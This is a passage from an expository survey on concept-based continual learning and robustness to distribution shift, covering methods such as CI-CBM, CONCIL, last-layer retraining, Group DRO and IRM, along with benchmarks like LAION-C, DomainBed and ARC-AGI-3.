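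Another experiment used no outside models, only a small network trained from scratch on PartImageNet, where people have marked the parts of each object. C³L reached 58.8% with these human masks and 59.1% with automatic masks, so the method doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini or SAM 3 in particular. The best competitor reached 52.7%, but the competitors didn't have the information in the human masks.

A version that applies the concept loss to every training image shows the value of that information most clearly. It scored 87.2% on CUB, compared with 86.1% for training on all the species at once without masks. A method that only prevented forgetting wouldn't be expected to beat 86.1%.

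One variant of C³L also tested the argument against saved maps fairly directly. It kept the concept masks but used the network's own saved relevance as the target inside them. It scored 80.1% on CUB and 80.3% on ImageNet-R, 3.5 and 2.4 points below the full method. The variant also changed the background loss, so fixed targets may explain only part of the difference.

### Pseudo-concepts for classes no longer in the data

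C³L uses concepts to guide training, but its final network has no concept layer. Javadi and colleagues propose CI-CBM, a label-free concept bottleneck model that adds concepts and classes as it learns, without storing old images.

The underlying image network stays frozen after the first phase. When new classes arrive, the model adds concepts for them, except those that nearly duplicate existing ones. The concept layer then trains on the new images, with a penalty if its scores for old concepts differ from those before the update.

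The label predictor also has to separate the new classes from old ones that are no longer in the data. Javadi and colleagues store only the average feature vector of each old class. For each old class, they find the new class with the most similar average and shift its images' features across:

pseudo-feature = f(x) − μ_new + μ_old

Here f(x) is the feature vector of an image from the new class, and the two μ's are the class averages. Suppose finches, the new class, average (5, 3), sparrows, an old class, averaged (2, 1), and one finch photograph has the features (5.5, 2.8). Its pseudo-sparrow is (2.5, 0.8), which differs from the sparrow average by (0.5, −0.2), the same amount by which the photograph differs from the finch average. The concept layer turns these pseudo-sparrow vectors into *pseudo-concepts*, and the label predictor trains on them alongside the real concept scores of the new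 classes.

Javadi and colleagues report that CI-CBM is on average 36 percentage points more accurate than earlier interpretable methods. That average reflects comparisons with IN2, a concept-based method from 2024 whose accuracy falls sharply as the number of phases grows. CI-CBM's lead over stronger methods was much smaller. It beat CONCIL, which Lai, Liao and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Learning New Concepts, Remembering the Old*, by 4.0 points on CUB, and CLG-CBM, another concept-based model, by 2.6 points.

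The researchers describe CI-CBM as comparable to black-box models. It beats many older ones but trails the best. The table gives accuracy averaged over all phases, with ten phases after or including the first:

| Dataset and image network | CI-CBM | Best black box |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, pretrained transformer | 88.0% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained transformer | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional network trained in the first phase | 60.5% | 68.2% |
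| ImageNet subset, convolutional network trained in the first phase | 66.2% | 75.4% |
| ImageNet subset, small transformer trained in the first phase | 54.6% | 75.5% |

Most of the 21-point gap in the last row must come from features of the design, such as the frozen network or the concept layer, rather than from forgetting. Even when Javadi and colleagues gave CI-CBM all the old training data, it reached only 58.9%.

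Almost all of the method's protection against forgetting comes from the pseudo-concepts. On CIFAR-100 with ten phases, accuracy was 68.8% with the full method and 26.3% without pseudo-concepts. Removing the penalty on changes to old concepts instead lowered accuracy only to 68.2%. Javadi and colleagues took the feature-shifting step from FeTrIL, a black-box method, so that step doesn't need human-readable concepts.

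### Separate concepts, shared network

Modular concepts are meant to let a model add "purple" without affecting "orange", because each concept has its own variable. Adding "purple" can still affect "orange" if the variables depend on a shared network, as they usually do. Suppose an object and the concept "orange" both have the vector (1, 0), and the score is their dot product, 1. If later training changes the object's vector to (0.6, 0.8), the score drops to 0.6 even though the vector for "orange" hasn't changed.

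CI-CBM's concepts still drift even though its image network is frozen, because the layer that computes the concept scores keeps training. Javadi and colleagues measured this drift on the ImageNet subset. For each concept unit, they used CLIP to rank 979 concepts by how well they matched the unit's activity on the test images, and counted the unit as correct if its intended concept ranked in the top five.

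| Training | Units correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 phases, no penalty on old concepts | 41.6% | 64.9% |
| 10 phases, with penalty | 74.9% | 66.2% |
| 20 phases, no penalty on old concepts | 23.6% | 66.1% |
| 20 phases, with penalty | 57.7% | 66.9% |

After 20 phases without the penalty, over three-quarters of the units no longer matched their names, yet accuracy was less than a point lower. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the mismatches, and users would have read explanations that named the wrong concepts. The penalty helped a lot but still left more than 40% of the units mismatched. CLIP also makes mistakes about concepts, so some of these mismatches may not be drift.

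Storing old classes as average concept scores also worked badly. When Javadi and colleagues did the shifting between classes in concept space instead of in the frozen network's features, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 68.8% to 35.8%. They attribute the drop to changes in the concept layer, which make the stored averages out of date. The named concepts were a less stable record of the old classes than the network's unnamed features.

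Lai and colleagues avoid gradient descent after the first phase. Their method, CONCIL, freezes the image network and fits the concept layer by regression. For one feature z and one concept c, the best weight is

w = Σ zc / (Σ z² + λ)

where λ is a small constant that keeps the weight from growing too large. Both sums are running totals, so the method can add each phase's data and discard the examples. The result is the same as if all the data had arrived at once, which Lai and colleagues call "absolute knowledge memory".

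Matching joint training doesn't guarantee that a network keeps every old skill. In the one-weight example, joint training gives θ = 0, which has a loss of 1 on both tasks. CONCIL's guarantee of matching joint training is also weaker for its label layer, which takes predicted concepts as input. That layer's running totals include predictions from earlier versions of the concept layer, and the current version would predict different values for the same images. CONCIL also needs concept labels for every training example.

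### Rehearsing the concepts

Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, studied systems that are given the correct rules from the start and then learn a series of tasks that share concepts. The rules were fixed, so they couldn't be forgotten, but the networks that recognised the concepts still forgot what they had learned. Combining the rules with ordinary replay helped, but it could also leave the system with a reasoning shortcut.

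Their method, COOL, uses *concept rehearsal*. It stores old examples together with the concept probabilities the network gave them, and penalises the network if its later probabilities differ. In their experiments, COOL kept performing well on sequences of tasks where other strategies failed.

A stored concept prediction can be wrong, just as a saved saliency map can. The network in the earlier example read 0 as 1, 1 as 0 and 2 as 1, and still got its sums right. If the next task includes 1 + 2 = 3, the network has to change its readings, and rehearsing the old ones would make that harder. COOL therefore also uses a small number of concept labels, so that the network learns the right meanings before it starts to rehearse them.

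## Can data, scale or retraining do as much without explicit concepts?

Most of the earlier experiments compared concept models with ordinary networks trained on a single dataset. Engineers can build stronger alternatives without naming any concepts, by training a network on more varied data or with a different objective, or by refitting only the last layer of an existing network.

### Effective robustness

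Models that score higher on familiar data usually score higher on shifted data too, so a rise in OOD accuracy may only mean that a model is better overall. Taori and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed *effective robustness*, which subtracts the OOD accuracy that a model's ID accuracy predicts:

effective robustness = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

Here β is a curve that researchers fit to ordinary models to predict accuracy on a new test set from accuracy on the original one. Suppose the curve predicts 63% on ImageNetV2 for a model that scores 75% on ImageNet, and 69% for a model that scores 81%. A model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 then has an effective robustness of 6 points. An ordinary model that scores 81% and 69% has an effective robustness of zero, although it is just as accurate on ImageNetV2.

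A model can also gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. Random guessing is equally accurate on both test sets, so replacing half of a model's answers with random guesses halves the drop in its accuracy from one set to the other. The measure is useful for finding out what makes models robust, but a hospital choosing a model should still look at its accuracy.

### What made CLIP robust?

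CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web, was among the first models to make large gains on this measure. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with the name of each class, so it needs no ImageNet labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reported that CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

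Learning from words does not seem to explain CLIP's robustness, so its success is not clear evidence that human-readable concepts help. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one kind of model on the photographs with this text, as CLIP does, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both kinds fell on roughly the same line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on shifted data, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's own trained language component raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

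They also tried to get CLIP's robustness with almost no language. They trained one model in the usual CLIP way on the images and captions in YFCC-15M, about 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr. They trained another on the images alone, then as a classifier on the 11% of photographs whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The CLIP model scored 37.9% on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on shifted test sets. The classifier scored 35.7% and 18.8%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

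Fang and colleagues concluded that the main cause was the greater diversity of the training images. Language helped indirectly, because captions let researchers train on varied images that nobody has labelled. The number of images alone can't explain the effect, since earlier studies found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

The earlier two-cue example shows why variety might matter more than quantity. In that example, the animal's shape was right 85% of the time and the background 95%. If photographs from other places lowered the background's accuracy to 80%, its weight would fall from 2.94 to 1.39, below the shape's 1.73, and the best rule would follow the shape when the two cues disagreed.

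Other researchers dispute the conclusion about language. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) cites a study in which training on captions beat training on images alone, provided the dataset was large and the captions were descriptive and consistent. However, that study measured transfer to new tasks, not effective robustness.

How robust a model appears also depends on which dataset is treated as familiar. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) cites a comparison that used YFCC-15M as well as ImageNet for this purpose. With YFCC-15M as the familiar data, no model, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others. Some of CLIP's apparent robustness may therefore reflect training data that already resembled the "unfamiliar" test images.

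### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

Web-scale training makes older robustness tests hard to interpret. ImageNet-C, a standard test from 2019, adds noise, blur and similar effects to photographs. Training only on clean ImageNet photographs doesn't expose a network to these effects, but training on web images can, because many are blurred or noisy. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found many of these effects in LAION, a large public collection of web images.

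They therefore designed six stranger distortions, each at five strengths. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, and another scatters small patches of other photographs over it. They applied the distortions to 273 photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as birds and boats, and tested 58 vision models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nineteen people also did the task in a darkened laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and two seconds to answer.

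The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. "Best model" is the highest score in each row among the 18 models whose results the paper lists in full, so different rows can refer to different models.

| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitches | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
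| Checkerboard of light and dark | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

The best single model, a large vision transformer called EVA-G, averaged 67.5%. The best people averaged 55.2%, GPT-4o 54.1% and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet 19.9%. EVA-G led that ResNet-50 by less than nine points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but by almost 48 under shift. Scale seems to matter as well as the source of the data. Of two CLIP models trained on LAION, the larger scored 57.3% and the smaller 36.4%, though they also divide images into patches of different sizes.

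Some of the models' advantage may come from shortcuts. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object, yet some models still identify it correctly. Li and colleagues think these models use the bits of background that remain visible. That works for a boat on water, but relying on the background would fail on Waterbirds. Models and people also tended to make mistakes on different pictures.

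The researchers also fine-tuned one model on 336,000 pictures with these distortions, and its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. Training on data that cover a shift can recover most of the lost accuracy, but someone has to anticipate the shift.

### Refitting the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM, then replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. A network trained on balanced backgrounds scored 94.7% on the same grey images. Even when the training set had no birds on mismatched backgrounds, accuracy was 94% on grey backgrounds and 38.4% on the ordinary test images.

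The information about the bird was therefore present, and the last layer was giving too much weight to the background. Their remedy has two steps:

- Train the whole network with ERM on all the data, including the skewed majority.
- Discard the last layer and fit a new one to a small set of images in which every group is equally common.

In the two-cue example, the background predicts the correct label only half the time in balanced data, so its weight becomes ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, while shape keeps its weight of 1.73. The real procedure fits the new layer to ten random balanced subsets and averages the weights. It also penalises large weights in a way that sets many weights to exactly zero.

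The table compares this remedy with ERM and with group-robust training, which the next part explains. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | ERM | Group-robust training | Last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| CelebA, hair colour | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| MultiNLI, pairs of sentences | 65.9% (82.8%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
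| CivilComments, toxic comments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

Refitting one layer raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, but lowered average accuracy by about four points on each. Large groups dominate these averages, so a model that stops using the background is bound to lose some average accuracy.

The Waterbirds network may have learned to recognise birds during its earlier training on ImageNet, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch. They used stacked pictures like those in Shah and colleagues' experiments, with an easy digit above a harder image. When the digit always predicted the label, the networks relied on it completely, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still recover the harder cue well in two of the three versions, and it recovered the cue in all three when the digit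 predicted 95% or 99% of the labels. A network can therefore learn the harder cue even when simplicity bias controls its answers.

But refitting the last layer can't supply what the network never learned. ResNet-50 tends to classify objects by texture. When a picture's texture and shape belonged to different classes, it chose the shape's class 21.4% of the time. Refitting the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

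The last layer may not be the best place to refit. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted linear classifiers to signals from different places inside 15 image models. On datasets with natural shifts or unusual styles, a signal from just inside the last block beat the block's usual output in 89% of comparisons, by 1.8 points on average. As images became more corrupted, the best place in the network tended to lie earlier and its advantage grew, but the researchers had to look at the test results to identify it.

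Engineers can also retrain the deeper layers without concepts. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports that its procedure raised the average PathoROB robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. The gains extended to five hospitals that contributed no data to the fine-tuning. The research comes from Waiv, a company that released two of the resulting models.

### Training for the worst group

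Group-robust training changes the objective instead of the last layer. Sagawa and colleagues' version, *Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation), chooses the parameters θ that minimise

max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

Suppose 99% of the training examples have an average loss of 0.1 and the other 1% have an average loss of 2. ERM minimizes the overall average, which is only 0.119, so it does little to change the model. Group DRO minimizes the highest group loss, which is 2, so it focuses on the small group until another group has a higher loss.

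But large networks can fit every training example. Once every loss is near zero, the worst group's training loss is too, so Group DRO's objective no longer differs from ERM's. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO helped only when they also kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, by strongly penalizing large weights or stopping training early. Worst-group accuracy then rose by 10 to 40 points. The same restrictions had made ERM worse on Waterbirds, because a network that can't fit every example fits the rare groups poorly unless the objective gives them priority.

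### Looking for rules that hold everywhere

Group DRO requires knowing which group each training example belongs to. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method, IRM, that requires knowing only which environment each example came from, such as a hospital or a camera. IRM looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment.

Suppose the background is right 95% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, while shape is right 85% of the time in both. The best background weight is 2.94 in the first environment and 1.39 in the second, so no single classifier that uses both cues is best in both places. A classifier that uses only shape has the same best weight, 1.73, everywhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) states the condition formally. A representation Φ, which turns an input into features, is acceptable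 if one classifier w achieves the lowest possible loss on those features in every environment e:

w ∈ argmin over w̄ of Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ), for every e

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. IRM picks the pair (Φ, w) with the lowest total loss among those that satisfy the condition. If the background predicted the label correctly 95% of the time in both environments, it would look as stable as shape, and the condition would not rule it out.

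The condition is hard to enforce, so engineers usually replace it with a penalty that is zero when w is the best classifier in each environment. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, in the setting it studies, a model can keep this penalty close to zero and match the invariant rule on nearly all the training data, yet behave like an ERM model when the test environment is far enough from the training ones.

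### Why ordinary training was hard to beat

Many researchers had reported better results than ERM, but they used different networks and tuned them differently. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods under the same conditions. Its test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, each on all but one of a dataset's domains, and tested each network on the domain left out.

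With tuning on data from the training domains, ERM's average accuracy was 67.0%. IRM scored 66.0% and Group DRO, with domains as groups, 65.5%. The best method, CORAL, which makes the features of different domains statistically similar, scored 67.2%. No method beat ERM by more than one point on average under any of the three tuning procedures.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that ERM did well because they used a larger network than most earlier studies, tuned it carefully and altered the training images with random crops and colour changes. Such changes can remove misleading cues. For example, a network can't rely on colours that vary at random. Although ERM was hard to beat, it scored only 47.2% on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, so it wasn't robust.

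On Colored MNIST, IRM's advantage over ERM depended on which data was used for tuning. In this dataset, colour predicts a digit's label in training, but the link reverses in one test domain. With settings tuned on images from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. With settings tuned on the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. IRM could find a better rule, but tuning on the training domains did not identify the settings it needed.

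Group DRO's poor result here is consistent with its success on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds test set contains the same four groups as the training set, in different proportions, so improving performance on the worst training group directly prepares the network for the test. When a network trained on photographs and paintings is tested on sketches, the test images belong to none of the training groups.

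### New tasks without prescribed concepts

All these tests measure whether a network can recognise familiar things in unfamiliar images. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, instead uses small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, but the best frontier model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

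In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The model scored 99.9% on a second harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the first score as the like-for-like figure.

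If Astra had no prescribed list of concepts and the games were new to it, these scores are evidence against the view that a system needs such a list to handle new tasks. Astra may well have formed its own concepts, but we can't identify them from a score or tell whether its explanations are faithful. Success at games also doesn't test whether a model would use a hospital tag to diagnose pneumonia, or how well it would do on the group of patients it diagnoses least accurately.

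It is also unclear how new the games were to the model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that developers often don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell exactly what counts as out-of-distribution.

Wang and colleagues also argue that some failures need outside help rather than a better network. A model trained before Messi changed teams can't work out his new team just from being asked about it. Adding a concept layer wouldn't help, but looking up the answer would. They propose systems that diagnose the kind of shift, choose a response such as a search or a calculator, and check the result. They acknowledge that their formal claim, that a model with tools can handle more inputs than one without, is true by construction. How well a system recognises that it needs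 help has to be tested.

### What each remedy requires

The remedies differ most in what someone has to provide beyond ordinary labelled training data:

| Remedy | What it needs |
|---|---|
| More varied pre-training | Up to hundreds of millions of images, and a lot of computing power |
| Refitting the last layer | Group labels for a small extra dataset, and very little computing power |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all the training data, and several full training runs |
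| IRM | Environment labels, and environments in which the misleading cue varies |
| Concept bottleneck with hand labels | Labels for every concept in every training image |
| Label-free concept bottleneck | A language model and a vision-language model that know the subject |

On Waterbirds, refitting the last layer gave a much higher worst-group accuracy (92.9%) than CBDebug's best result (79.4%). However, the experiments were separate and used different networks, and CBDebug's users marked unwanted concepts instead of labelling groups. Neither study compared the two approaches on the same network with the same amount of human help, because Kirichenko and colleagues tested no concept models and the CBDebug study tested only concept models.

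Direct comparisons have produced mixed results. In the traffic experiment with new rules, the network built on CLIP's features beat the concept bottleneck model and both rule-based systems. But on X-rays with a reversed shortcut, KnoBo clearly beat a linear probe. Like the refitted layer on Waterbirds, the probe is a new last layer on an existing network, but the researchers fitted it to the skewed training data. Refitting works on Waterbirds because the new data are balanced. A hospital whose records all contain the same shortcut may have no balanced data.

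Where researchers can collect balanced data, group labels take much less work than concept labels. Marking the background in 1,000 photographs takes 1,000 judgements, while marking Koh and colleagues' 112 concepts in them takes 112,000. But someone has to know that the background is the problem before they can label it. Concept labels don't require that knowledge, and they let users inspect and correct named values, which none of the other remedies does.
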